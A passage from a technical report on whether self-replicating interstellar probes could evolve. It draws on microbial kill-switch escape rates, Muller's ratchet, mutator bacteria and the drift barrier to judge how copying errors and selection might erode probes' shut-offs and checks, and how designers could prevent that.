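| Toxin protection, bacteria | 1.4 × 10^-5 per division | 1.4 million |
| Unstable essential protein, yeast | Below 10^-8 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Two-layered switch, yeast | Below about 10^-9 | Fewer than about 100 |
| Overlapping genes, bacteria in the laboratory | Below 10^-10 | Fewer than 10 |
| Overlapping genes, after passage through mice | 10^-7 | 10,000 |
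| Several kinds of dependence, bacteria | Below 1.3 × 10^-12 | Fewer than 0.13 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes that laboratories have no standard way to measure escape. The overlapping genes come closest to the Foresight guideline, but their estimated escape frequency was at least 1,000 times higher after the bacteria had lived in mice, so results from one environment may not predict results in another.

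"Below" means that the experiment was too small to measure the true frequency. If none of 10^9 cells escapes, the frequency is probably under 3 × 10^-9, but it could be anywhere below that. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports frequencies between 1.8 × 10^-6 and 2.9 × 10^-5 for 18 bacterial strains, but most of these are the test's detection limits. Short tests can also miss slow escapees. In *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, some yeast cultures showed no significant change in growth for up to 70 hours.

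Most known escapees had mutations in the safeguard itself. In the yeast with the CRISPR kill switch, the mutations were in the RNA that guides the cutting enzyme and in the genes the enzyme was meant to cut. Cells can also escape through mutations outside the safeguard. Some safeguards put a code word for the synthetic amino acid into an essential gene, and a mutation elsewhere can make the cell insert a natural amino acid there instead. The designers of the two-layered yeast switch blocked this route after studying how cells escaped.

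These experiments support the general strategy but don't give an escape rate for probes. A cell can't scramble its entire genome in response to one mutation, as a probe could, so a probe could be much more fragile than any of these microbes. But the tests lasted days or weeks, while a line of probes in the reference case lasts 20,000 generations.

### Several safeguards and their costs

The failure rates of independent safeguards multiply, as those of independent verifiers do, so two safeguards that each fail once in a million copying events fail together once in a trillion. The multilayered bacteria use this principle, and their designers compare it to cancer, which needs at least two mutations because animal cells have at least two independent controls on growth. The rates can't simply be multiplied if the safeguards share a part. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing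 bacteria* warns that a single mutation may disable two safeguards if the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, controls both.

The one-in-a-trillion figure also fails if a lineage can lose its safeguards one at a time. Suppose a probe replicates normally after losing one of two safeguards, and nothing restores the lost safeguard. Over 20,000 generations, a line of descent has about a 2 per cent chance of losing each safeguard and about a one in 2,500 chance of losing both. To keep the one-in-a-trillion figure, designers would have to make the loss of either safeguard fatal or restore the missing one in every generation.

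Selection speeds up the loss of any safeguard that slows replication. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that kill switches often leak a little toxin even when off, so mutants with broken switches grow faster and take over. If a safeguard reduces fitness by 1 per cent, mutants without it can go from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. *Safety by design* therefore recommends safeguards that leave engineered cells about as fit as wild ones under permitted conditions.

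Encryption meets this requirement easily. Decrypting the blueprint might take a probe an hour out of a 1,000-year step, so a variant that skipped it would replicate only about one part in 10 million faster. A variant that lost a limit on the number of daughters would gain more, because the limit's purpose is to reduce replication. The limit therefore needs the protection of encryption more than any other part of the blueprint.

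### The price of fragility

A fragile fleet loses every daughter whose blueprint contains an uncorrected error, even if the error would otherwise have been harmless. At 10^-15 errors per bit, it loses one daughter in 1,000. At 10^-13, it loses nearly one in ten, whereas a design in which only one bit in 100 affected replication would lose about one in 1,000. At 10^-12, the fragile fleet would die out if each probe built only two daughters.

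A fragile blueprint therefore needs good error correction, and designers should add the error-correcting code after applying the all-or-nothing transform. When a probe reads its blueprint, the code then repairs wrong bits before decryption, and only an error the code misses scrambles the file. In the opposite order, a single wrong bit would scramble both the data and the check bits before the code could act, leaving far too many errors to repair. At the upset rate of Gravity Probe B's memory, the blueprint would then be useless almost at once.

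With the right order and 11 regularly scrubbed copies, fragility would do the reference fleet almost no harm, provided that errors are independent. If a shared fault got through, the probe could not replicate until a neighbour sent it a good copy. A damaged replacement would fail to decode, so it would not produce a viable variant.

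## Muller's ratchet and the decay of lineages

An uncorrected error leaves a probe sterile if its design is fragile, but in a more tolerant design many errors would do only slight harm, such as slowing a furnace or wasting fuel. A probe with such a fault still replicates, and its descendants inherit the fault and add new ones. A lineage that copied its blueprint badly might therefore wear out before selection could make it dangerous. Biologists have studied this kind of decay in asexual organisms, which inherit their genes from a single parent much as a probe inherits its blueprint.

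### How the ratchet turns

The geneticist Hermann Muller wrote in 1964 that a population without sex "incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism". *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, a chapter on the evolution of sex, explains his idea with an imaginary population in which only five members carry the fewest harmful mutations.

Suppose five probes in an isolated group still have undamaged blueprints. Accidents might destroy all five, or all their daughters might pick up new faults. Either way, the best blueprints left have one fault each. Chance can also remove the most damaged probes, but new faults soon produce more like them. Only an error that exactly reversed an earlier one could bring back an undamaged blueprint. In time the group loses its one-fault probes in the same way, then its two-fault probes, and so on. Biologists call each loss a click of the ratchet.

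Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, put numbers on this process. Let *U* be the average number of new harmful faults per copy, and suppose that each fault reduces a probe's output of working daughters by a fraction *s*. If faults strike at random, a fraction e^(−*U*) of an undamaged probe's daughters are undamaged too. The undamaged probes can keep a steady share of the population only if the average probe does worse than they do by the same factor, so average fitness settles at e^(−*U*) of the original's. When probes have *m* faults on average, scattered at random, average fitness is about e^(−*sm*). The two expressions are equal when *m* = *U*/*s*, and the share of probes with no faults is then e^(−*U*/*s*). In a population of *N*,

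undamaged members = *N* × e^(−*U*/*s*)

If each copy gains one harmful fault on average and each fault reduces replication by 10 per cent, the average probe has 10 faults and replicates about 37 per cent as well as the original. One probe in 22,000 is undamaged. A population of 10^11 in which every probe competed with every other would keep about 4.5 million undamaged members. An isolated group of 1,000 would have an average of 0.05, so it would lose its last undamaged probe, the first turn of the ratchet, almost at once.

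*Quantitative Variation in Finite Parthenogenetic Populations* (Wagner and Gabriel, 1990) cites a rule of thumb that the best group lasts about ten generations per member. In a simulation of 100,000 individuals with the same ratio of *U* to *s*, the best group had five members and the ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations, about half as fast as the rule predicts.

The rule is much too pessimistic for large groups. According to *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013), a large best group disappears only through a rare, large fluctuation, at a rate that falls exponentially with the group's size multiplied by *s*. For the mixed population of 10^11, that product is about 450,000, so the ratchet would practically never click during the fleet's lifetime. *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that it must click eventually in any finite population. *Loss of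 least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) notes that it would never click in an infinite population with these costs. The ratchet is therefore a different process from Eigen's error threshold.

Probes at stars 5 light years apart would be closer to many isolated groups than to one mixed population.

### Mutational meltdown

Haigh's formula assumes a constant population size. *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (Lynch, Burger and colleagues, 1993) models a population that harmful mutations can shrink. Each adult has *R* offspring, and each harmful mutation lowers an offspring's chance of survival. A new lineage accumulates mutations quickly at first, because its members differ too little for selection to have much effect. The rate then slows and becomes steady. Once average survival falls below 1/*R*, adults leave fewer than one surviving offspring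 each on average, and the population shrinks. A smaller population loses the members with the fewest mutations by chance more often, so mutations accumulate faster and the population shrinks further, until it dies out. Lynch and colleagues call this process a *mutational meltdown*.

With one fault per copy and each fault reducing fitness by 10 per cent, probes that built ten daughters each could withstand about 12 clicks of the ratchet before their numbers began to fall. Probes that built three would start to decline after the first click, and probes that built two would decline even without the ratchet.

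Larger populations last longer, but not by much when mutations are frequent. In simulations with one mutation per individual, each reducing fitness by 2.5 per cent, raising the maximum population from 32 to 2,048 lengthened survival by only about half. Lynch and colleagues conclude that asexual lineages are very unlikely to last more than a few thousand generations, unless they are large enough to produce mutations that reverse or offset the damage. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* reports that the lack of such mutations in a shrinking population matters more than the build-up of harmful ones.

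Severe faults threaten a lineage less than mild ones. Selection removes a very harmful mutation before it can spread, and a lethal one cannot turn the ratchet at all. Lynch and colleagues suggest that this may be how mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have lasted about a billion years with little or no exchange of genes. Animal mitochondria have lost their genes for proofreading and repairing DNA, and keep only one copy of genes that the cell nucleus duplicates, so damage tends to disable a mitochondrion outright. *Why are viral genomes so fragile?* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of viruses that repeatedly shrink to a few individuals and regrow, in which fragile genomes do better in the long run. An all-or-nothing blueprint would likewise protect a fleet from the ratchet, because a probe with a damaged blueprint would have no working daughters.

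### Experiments with repeated bottlenecks

Researchers speed up the ratchet by starting each new population from one or a few members of the previous one. In such a *bottleneck*, chance determines which mutations survive.

RNA viruses decline quickly under this treatment because they mutate so often. *Rapid fitness losses in mammalian RNA virus clones due to Muller's ratchet* (Duarte, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) documents this decline. HIV did especially badly. After researchers took ten clones through 15 transfers, only four could still produce viable virus, and three of those had lost much of their fitness.

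Organisms that copy their genes more accurately decline far more slowly. In *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*, Andersson and Hughes (1996) grew 444 lineages of *Salmonella* bacteria for 1,700 generations, and only 1 per cent showed an obvious loss of fitness.

Experiments with yeast have provided direct evidence of a meltdown. For about 2,900 generations, researchers kept 12 populations of an ordinary strain and 12 of a strain that mutated about 100 times as often. Each population had an effective size of about 250. Two populations died out, both from the fast-mutating strain, and one of them did so just after a large loss of fitness. When the researchers revived frozen samples of that population, only those from after the loss died out again. The ordinary strain's populations grew fitter on average.

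Whether a lineage decays depends on how much it grows between bottlenecks, as well as on how narrow they are. In *How to survive the mutational meltdown*, Lafforgue, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024) passed tobacco etch virus through quinoa plants, where they estimate that only one to five virus particles start each infected spot. The virus lost fitness under repeated severe bottlenecks and held steady under moderate ones. It gained fitness when they alternated severe bottlenecks with large expansions in tobacco plants.

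Selection also affects these experiments more than researchers usually assume. In bacterial experiments, a single founder grows into a colony of about 10^8 cells before the next transfer. Mahilkar, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments*, simulated this growth and found that it nearly doubles the share of observed mutations that are beneficial. The experiments may therefore underestimate how fast a lineage would decay if chance alone chose each founder.

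### Few founders at the settlement front

A spreading population goes through bottlenecks without an experimenter's help, because the few individuals at its edge start each new settlement. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* describes a test in which ten fast-mutating lines of *E. coli* spread outwards for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations. Mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate, and by the end all ten lines formed smaller colonies than at the start. The colonies' growth rate hardly changed for about 12 days before it began to fall, because most of the beneficial mutations arose early.

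For probes, the bottleneck could be a single founder per system. If chance decides which daughter founds the next system, selection has no effect along the line of descent, and faults accumulate at the full rate *U*. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, a study of an all-female fish, gives the number of clicks before a population starts to shrink as log(1/*R*)/log(1 − *s*). If each probe builds two daughters (*R* = 2) and each fault reduces the number of working daughters by 10 per cent (*s* = 0.1), the formula gives 6.6, so the seventh fault brings that number below one. The table shows how far a line of probes with the reference blueprint would get before that happened.

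| Errors per bit copied | Harmful faults per copy | Generations to seven faults | Distance covered (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 1 | 7 | 35 |
| 10^-13 | 0.1 | 70 | 350 |
| 10^-15 | 0.001 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| 10^-17 | 0.00001 | 700,000 | The whole disc |

In these figures, every wrong bit counts as a mildly harmful fault. If only one in 100 were harmful and the rest had no effect, each line would last 100 times as long. Like Kowald's model of declining machine tools, the calculation predicts that probes would stay within a limited sphere around their home, but only if copying is poor.

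### What stops the ratchet

New errors that exactly reverse old ones are too rare to help, because in a blueprint of 10^12 bits, only one new error in a trillion would fall on any particular wrong bit.

Changes elsewhere can offset the damage. If a fault makes a probe's arm too long, another that shortens the bracket might restore its reach. Estimates of mutation from fruit flies imply that insects that reproduce without sex should die out within a few hundred generations, yet many such species exist. Wagner and Gabriel studied compensation as a possible explanation. In their model of traits that work best at an intermediate value, such as body size, fitness stopped falling while the genes went on changing. They doubted that this could continue indefinitely, since a genome may have a limited capacity to compensate. *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation* reports that foot-and-mouth disease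 virus recovers lost fitness mainly through new mutations and very rarely through true reversals. *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet* (2011) makes the more general claim in its title. A lineage that survived by compensation would keep working while its blueprint moved further from the original, which is a form of evolution.

Sex stops the ratchet by recombining genes. Two parents with mutations in different places can have offspring with neither mutation, as *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains. Even occasional recombination can be enough. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models 1,000 plants with about 1.1 harmful mutations per generation. Without recombination, the ratchet clicks every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on how the rate is calculated. A recombination rate of 6 per cent restores the least damaged group within one generation.

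Bacteria can achieve something similar by taking up stray DNA, including DNA from dead cells. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds that this stops the build-up of mutations if it happens often enough, even though the stray DNA is on average more damaged than the DNA it replaces. However, *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* models a billion gut bacteria and finds that even generous amounts of recombination could not prevent decay, because each mutation did so little harm that selection acted on it too slowly.

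Probes could do better by comparing blueprints, because they would not need selection to pick out the good copies. Suppose three probes each have ten faults that arose independently. The chance that any two share a wrong bit is about 3 × 10^-10, so a majority vote on every bit would almost certainly recover the original, even though none of the three had an intact copy. A hash of the original blueprint would confirm the result. The vote fails for any fault the probes share, and in an isolated group a fault usually spreads to every member soon after the ratchet clicks. The group would then need a copy from outside to correct it.

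### Does decay make runaway variants harmless?

The argument for relying on decay to stop probes from evolving is that most mutations with any effect are harmful, so a lineage that makes enough copying errors to produce many variants also damages them quickly. Frequent mutation doesn't guarantee rapid improvement either. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues followed bacteria with four different mutation rates for 3,000 generations and found that high rates limited adaptation (*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, 2018).

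But the fleet's designers would have to worry about the most successful lineage, and they could learn little about it from the average one. If decay ended 999 of every 1,000 runaway lineages, the survivors could replace the lost numbers by doubling for ten generations. The declining lineages would also leave stars and material unclaimed for any lineage that improved.

Decay is also weakest in the variants that multiply most. A probe that ignored its quota could build a huge population in one asteroid belt before its descendants moved on, much as the plant virus did in tobacco. Selection among billions of competing probes could then remove damaged blueprints and favor improved ones. Even a lineage that never improved could do its harm before it decayed, since a lineage of Barlow's probes would need only 38 doublings to use up the solar system's asteroid belt.

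The ratchet also acts only on faults that reduce replication. A broken shut-off doesn't, so selection would not preserve a working one, and a lineage could lose it while the factory still worked well. Bacteria lose functions in this way. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* recounts how *Salmonella* lineages without access to other cells' genes lost the ability to make some amino acids. Such cells can still grow wherever their surroundings supply the missing ones. Losing a function can also be an advantage. In *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, about a quarter of the deletions tested in *Salmonella* made the bacteria fitter under at least one set of conditions. A less fit replicator also doesn't always do less damage. For example, the fitness of foot-and-mouth disease virus did not correlate with its capacity to kill cells.

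At 10^-15 errors per bit, about 100 probes in the reference fleet would have broken shut-offs, and each one's lineage would last about 7,000 generations under the table's assumptions. At 10^-17, only one such probe would be expected, but its lineage could cross the galaxy many times before the ratchet stopped it.

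## Selection on the accuracy of copying

This report has so far treated error rates as fixed, but the accuracy of copying is heritable. A probe's blueprint describes its memory, scrubbing program and verifiers, so a wrong bit in the blueprint can make a probe's copying less accurate, and its daughters inherit the lower accuracy. Natural selection could then weaken the error correction meant to prevent evolution.

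In living things, too, genes encode the machinery that copies them. Biologists have found that less accurate copying can spread because it produces useful mutations or saves time and energy. They have also found that selection has no effect on very small differences in accuracy.

### Mutators in Lenski's bacteria

A *mutator* is a variant that copies itself less accurately than its ancestors did. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so a mutator leaves slightly fewer healthy offspring. But in an asexual population, offspring inherit all their parent's genes together, so if a mutator's descendant gains a beneficial mutation and its lineage takes over, the faulty copying spreads with it. Biologists call this hitchhiking.

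The best evidence comes from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. By generation 50,000, six had become mutators, typically with about 100 times the original rate of single-letter mutations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) dates the lasting mutations that caused this to about generations 2,250, 2,750, 4,750, 7,250, 26,250 and 34,750. In three of the other six populations, mobile pieces of DNA began to move around the genome more often.

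The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* calculates the odds of hitchhiking. The ancestor made only about 0.0005 single-letter mutations per genome per generation. Most offspring of a mutator with 100 times that rate still have no new mutations, so being a mutator reduces fitness by only about 1 per cent. New mutators arise at a rate of 10^-6 to 10^-5 per generation. Dividing that rate by the 1 per cent reduction in fitness shows that new mutators replace those that selection removes when mutators make up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the population.

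If mutators make up 0.05 per cent of the population, and each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next successful mutation, the chance that a mutator produces it is 5 per cent. After 14 successful mutations have taken over the population, the chance that at least one arose in a mutator is more than 50 per cent. Once mutators make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next successful mutation will arise in a mutator.

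The same arithmetic applies to probes. A mutator's disadvantage and its extra chance of an improvement both grow in proportion to its error rate, so the error rate cancels out, leaving only the share of harmful mutations that damage accuracy. That share is about 5 per cent on the LTEE's figures. If a million of the reference blueprint's 10^12 bits specify the checking system, and any wrong bit does some harm, the share for probes is one in a million. A small checking system would therefore make hitchhiking much rarer. By contrast, Sprouffske and colleagues assign 2.8 per cent of *E. coli*'s coding DNA to genes that affect the mutation rate.

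Mutators also have an advantage only when beneficial mutations are possible. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, researchers exposed 20 lines of *E. coli* to rising concentrations of ethanol for about two years. Only eight lines came to tolerate 7 per cent ethanol or more, and the researchers link this tolerance to high mutation rates. Probes already suited to their task would have less to gain from mutations, except those that disable a restraint such as the shut-off. A mutator with 100 times the original error rate would be 100 times as likely, per copy, to build a daughter with a broken shut-off.

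### How the bacteria regained accuracy

As a population adapts, beneficial mutations become scarcer and the harm from inaccurate copying matters more. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension*, found that one population in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) had acquired a mutation that raised its error rate about 150-fold. Two lineages within it later reduced that rate independently, by about 40 to 60 per cent. According to the LTEE's account, the reason accuracy returns in stages may be that halving an error rate 100 times the ancestor's removes half the harm but still leaves the lineage with 50 times the ancestor's supply of beneficial mutations.

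Maddamsetti and Grant found that the mutation rate fell clearly in three of the six mutator populations and slightly in a fourth. In one population, a repair gene had gained a fourth copy of a six-letter sequence that originally appeared three times in a row. Losing the extra copy restored the gene, and by generation 42,250 the restored version had taken over. Enzymes often slip when they copy repeated sequences, so this kind of mutation is unusually easy to reverse.

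Bacteria can also regain accurate copying without reversing the original damage. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* describes a strain that lacked eight DNA letters of a repair gene. Within 1,500 generations, it produced variants with mutation rates more than 35 times lower, although the gene was still broken.

A lineage of probes could regain accuracy in similar ways, but selection would favour this only if it led to more working daughters. Regaining accuracy would not restore a shut-off that the lineage had lost in the meantime.

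### Why accuracy takes time and energy

Cells correct their DNA in stages. According to lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017), copying alone makes about one error in 10^5 letters. Proofreading during copying reduces this to one in 10^7, and later repair to one in 10^9.

The theory of *kinetic proofreading*, which John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio developed in the 1970s, explains how such checks work and why they aren't free. A molecular machine has to pick the right building block from among similar wrong ones. It can tell them apart because wrong blocks bind less tightly and fall off sooner. If the machine spends no energy on the choice, and both kinds of block are equally common, the ratio of wrong to right blocks can't be lower than

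e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is the difference in binding energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

Ribosomes, which build proteins, need a much lower error rate than binding alone could give. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that binding alone would give a rate above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, a protein 300 units long would come out perfect only about twice in 10 million attempts. Getting it right half the time requires an error rate of about 0.2 per cent.

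Proofreading uses the same small difference in binding more than once:

1. A block binds to the machine, and most wrong blocks fall off.
2. The machine spends fuel to move the remaining block into a second state, which blocks from outside can't easily enter.
3. The block has another chance to fall off before the machine locks it in place.

If each stage lets through one wrong block for every 100 right ones, two stages let through one for every 10,000. The machine needs the fuel because without it blocks could enter the second state directly and skip the first test. The machine also loses time and throws away some good blocks. If each stage rejects 10 per cent of the right blocks, two stages reject 19 per cent. A probe that tests its parts twice would take longer too, and would scrap some good ones.

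### Measured trade-offs between speed and accuracy

The poliovirus that evolved more accurate copying under the mutagen ribavirin became slower. Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018) found in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence* that without the drug, this virus was 78 per cent as fit as the ordinary virus. They selected for speed by collecting new viruses after 4.5 hours and using them to infect fresh cells. In all five lineages, the mutation for accuracy reverted within 15 rounds. When the researchers made reversion harder by changing three letters of the gene instead of one, four of five lineages acquired a pair of other mutations that together raised fitness and the error rate.

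The researchers also measured the enzyme that copies the virus's genome. The table compares the ordinary enzyme with a more accurate mutant, and with versions of that mutant that gained further mutations as the virus grew.

| Enzyme | Right letters added per second | How many times faster it adds right letters than wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 | 8,800 |
| Accurate mutant | 4.0 | 40,000 |
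| Accurate mutant with first change | 8.5 | 11,000 |
| Accurate mutant with second change | 9.8 | 13,000 |
| Accurate mutant with both changes | 17 | 3,500 |

Each change made the accurate mutant faster and less accurate. But the enzyme with both changes is slower and less accurate than the ordinary one, so a machine can gain both speed and accuracy if its design is poor enough. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues more generally that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only at the limits of what a system can do, although it finds that real proofreading systems operate close to those limits.

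Some virologists think that RNA viruses mutate quickly because genetic diversity helps them adapt, not because accurate copying is slow. *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* calls the earlier conclusions about poliovirus largely correlational and theoretical. When Fitzsimmons and colleagues grew the ordinary and accurate polioviruses for 20 rounds in human cells, the ordinary one gained fitness only slightly faster. In mouse cells, the accurate one gained fitness faster. The evidence favours selection for speed, at least in poliovirus.

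### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed another reason why copying stays imperfect. As copying becomes more accurate, fewer errors remain to remove, so each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is smaller than the effect of chance, roughly 1/*N*_e, and selection can't maintain the improvement. Biologists call this limit the *drift barrier*. The effective population size, *N*_e, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. It is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals.

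In sexual species, selection against mutators is weak. As *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains, recombination soon separates a mutator gene from most of the harmful mutations it causes, so the gene reduces its carriers' fitness by roughly the harm done by one generation's mutations. A gene that adds 0.01 harmful mutations per generation, each reducing fitness by 1 per cent, therefore reduces fitness by only 10^-4. Selection could remove it from a population with an *N*_e of a million, but hardly from one with an *N*_e of 1,000. In an asexual lineage, such as that of the probes, the mutations stay with the mutator and the reduction in fitness builds up to about 1 per cent.

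The theory predicts that species with larger populations copy their genes more accurately, and they broadly do. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, mutation rates per letter differ by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 between single-celled organisms with huge populations and vertebrates with much smaller ones. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues found the same pattern for inserted and deleted letters in 14 species (*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, 2016).

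But Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, estimated the barrier for nine species and found that all of them mutate much faster than it requires. The table gives the estimated barrier and the mutation rate for five of these species, in mutations per functional genome per generation.

| Species | Effective population size | Estimated barrier | Observed rate | Observed rate ÷ barrier |
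|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^-7 | 8.3 × 10^-4 | 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10^7 | 5 × 10^-7 | 1.7 × 10^-3 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^-3 | 0.19 | 130 |
| Mouse | 10^5 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10^4 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

Liu and Zhang also let yeast lines accumulate random mutations for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from a single cell so that selection had little effect. If yeast had already reached the barrier, random mutations should nearly always have made its copying less accurate. Of the 44 lines in their main comparison, 19 had significantly higher mutation rates than the ancestor, but 13 had significantly lower ones, and in ten of those 13 the rate was half the ancestor's or less. Liu and Zhang conclude that selection keeps yeast from copying more accurately, either because greater accuracy reduces fitness in other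 ways or because some mutations are useful.

Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, point out that biologists use mutation rates to estimate *N*_e, so a higher measured mutation rate automatically gives a lower estimate of *N*_e. This could produce part of the pattern by itself. Their alternative model uses genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature, and accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in mutation rates. However, it covers only 19 organisms, and accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation when it predicts each organism's rate from data on the others.

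### Probes that start beyond the barrier

Engineers can build a machine that copies more accurately than any selection could produce. Even in a fleet of 10^11 probes that all competed with one another, selection could not hold faults much below one in 10^11 copying events. At that rate, perfect copying would increase the number of sound daughters by only one part in 10^11, too small an advantage for selection to preserve against chance. In the reference case, 11 regularly scrubbed copies of the blueprint give about one wrong bit in 2 × 10^17 copying events, if errors are independent. The fleet would therefore start with a fault rate about 2 million times below the limit of selection.

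Selection would therefore do nothing to preserve the extra accuracy. A variant with nine copies of its blueprint instead of 11 would still have fewer than one fault per 10^11 copying events, too few for selection to act against it. But it would benefit from any time or material saved by making less memory.

Whether such a saving matters depends on its size. Suppose that checks take up 1 per cent of the 500 years of building, and a variant omits them. Its cycle falls from 1,000 years to 995. If probes build daughters at a steady rate and losses keep the fleet's size constant, the variant builds about 0.5 per cent more daughters in the same time, an advantage *s* of 0.005. If the fleet also mixes freely, so that any probe's daughter can replace any other probe, the ratio of variants to originals grows by a factor of e^0.005 per generation. Starting from one probe in 10^11, the variant would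 reach half the fleet after

ln(10^11)/0.005 ≈ 25.3/0.005 ≈ 5,000 generations

or 5 million years. The table shows how long this would take for other checks.

| Time saved per 1,000-year cycle | Advantage, *s* | Generations to reach half the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 1.3 years | 0.0013 | 20,000 |
| 9 days | 0.000025 | 1 million |
| 20 minutes | 4 × 10^-8 | 670 million |

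Hashing the blueprint takes about 20 minutes, so probes that skipped it would gain no noticeable advantage even over a billion years. Inspecting parts could easily take years, so selection would mainly favor probes that skip physical inspection, which error-correcting codes can't replace.

Selection would not remove every slow check. A variant that skipped checks would lose more than it gained if the omission caused more than about 0.5 per cent of its daughters to fail. The checks vulnerable to selection are those that don't help a probe to reproduce, such as testing the switch that is supposed to stop it.

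### Why distance slows the takeover

Probes around different stars can't mix freely. A daughter that flies 5 light years can compete only for places near its parent. Even if every generation flew in the same direction, a variant's lineage would travel 25,000 light years in 5,000 generations, a quarter of the way across the galaxy's disc.

The variant would spread much more slowly through a settled region, because it would have to displace established probes and its advantage over them is only 0.5 per cent. The geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1937 model of how a beneficial gene spreads gives a rough estimate of the speed. If each new generation travels 5 light years in a random direction, the variant would advance about 0.3 light years per generation, or 1,400 light years in 5,000 generations, and would take about 350,000 generations to cross the disc. If the established probes lasted indefinitely,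 the variant would have nowhere to spread. The estimate doesn't apply at the settlement front, where the next stars are empty.

### The first fault in the checking system

The main reply to this argument is that the process it describes does not begin until a heritable fault in the checking system occurs and survives. New mutators appear constantly in bacteria, but a probe's checks also protect the part of the blueprint that describes the checks themselves, so high accuracy tends to preserve itself.

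Suppose a million bits specify the checks. At 10^-17 errors per bit, the expected number of faults in those bits across the reference fleet is one. With 11 scrubbed copies of the blueprint, it is about 5 × 10^-13. Not all of these faults would save time, and a single variant with a 0.5 per cent advantage has only about a 1 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage in a fleet of constant size.

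The reply is convincing for independent bit errors but weaker for shared faults. If one copying event in a billion damaged most copies of the blueprint at once and so removed a resource-intensive check, about one of the resulting 100 variants would establish a lineage. A self-reproducing fault in an inspection instrument could have the same effect.

### Checks that a variant gains nothing by losing

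Designers can avoid some of this selection by arranging the work so that nothing waits for a check. If a test rig examines finished bearings while the furnace is still making steel for the next parts, skipping the test doesn't shorten the cycle. But building the rig takes time and material, which a variant whose blueprint left it out would save. Testing parts with equipment that the factory needs anyway would be better.

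A stronger method is to make checking part of building. New bearings often need to run under load to smooth their surfaces, and the machine that does this can also measure friction and reject bad ones. A variant that skipped this step would get rough bearings. Encrypting the blueprint has the same effect, since a probe can't read its instructions without decrypting them.

A fixed waiting period would be simpler but less reliable. If the factory released each daughter only on a set date, a variant that skipped its checks would gain no time. But the timer could also fail, and a probe that lost both the timer and the checks would replicate faster.

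The test of the shut-off needs this kind of protection most. Designers could route the factory's power through the shut-off switch and have the furnace start only after the switch had opened and closed correctly several times. A daughter that skipped the test would then have no power to build with, unless another fault had bypassed the switch.

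## Selection for speed at a settlement front

At the settlement front, probes would compete to claim the next empty stars. Biologists have studied similar competition among animals and plants spreading into new territory, where the individuals at the edge often come to travel faster than those behind.

### Spatial sorting

Suppose two types of probe both build two daughters every 1,000 years. The first type's daughters fly 5 light years in 500 years, and the second type's fly 10. Both types leave the same number of offspring, but after 20 generations every probe more than 100 light years from home is of the second type, and all the probes that settle the space beyond will be too.

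Genes for dispersal can become common at an expanding front even if they don't affect the number of offspring. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this *spatial sorting* in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. They simulated a population with such genes and found no net selection on them after 500 generations in a stable range, but after 100 generations of expansion, genes for frequent dispersal were common at the front. In Price's equation, the covariance between these genes and fitness would be zero for the population as a whole, because the equation measures fitness by the number of offspring.

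Shine and his co-authors compare the process to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. The boats with the most skilled rowers take the lead. If boats that are close together then swap rowers, some of the leaders get even better crews. Swapping rowers represents sexual reproduction, which probes would lack. Sorting could therefore put the fastest lineage of probes in front, but it couldn't combine one lineage's better engine with another's quicker factory.

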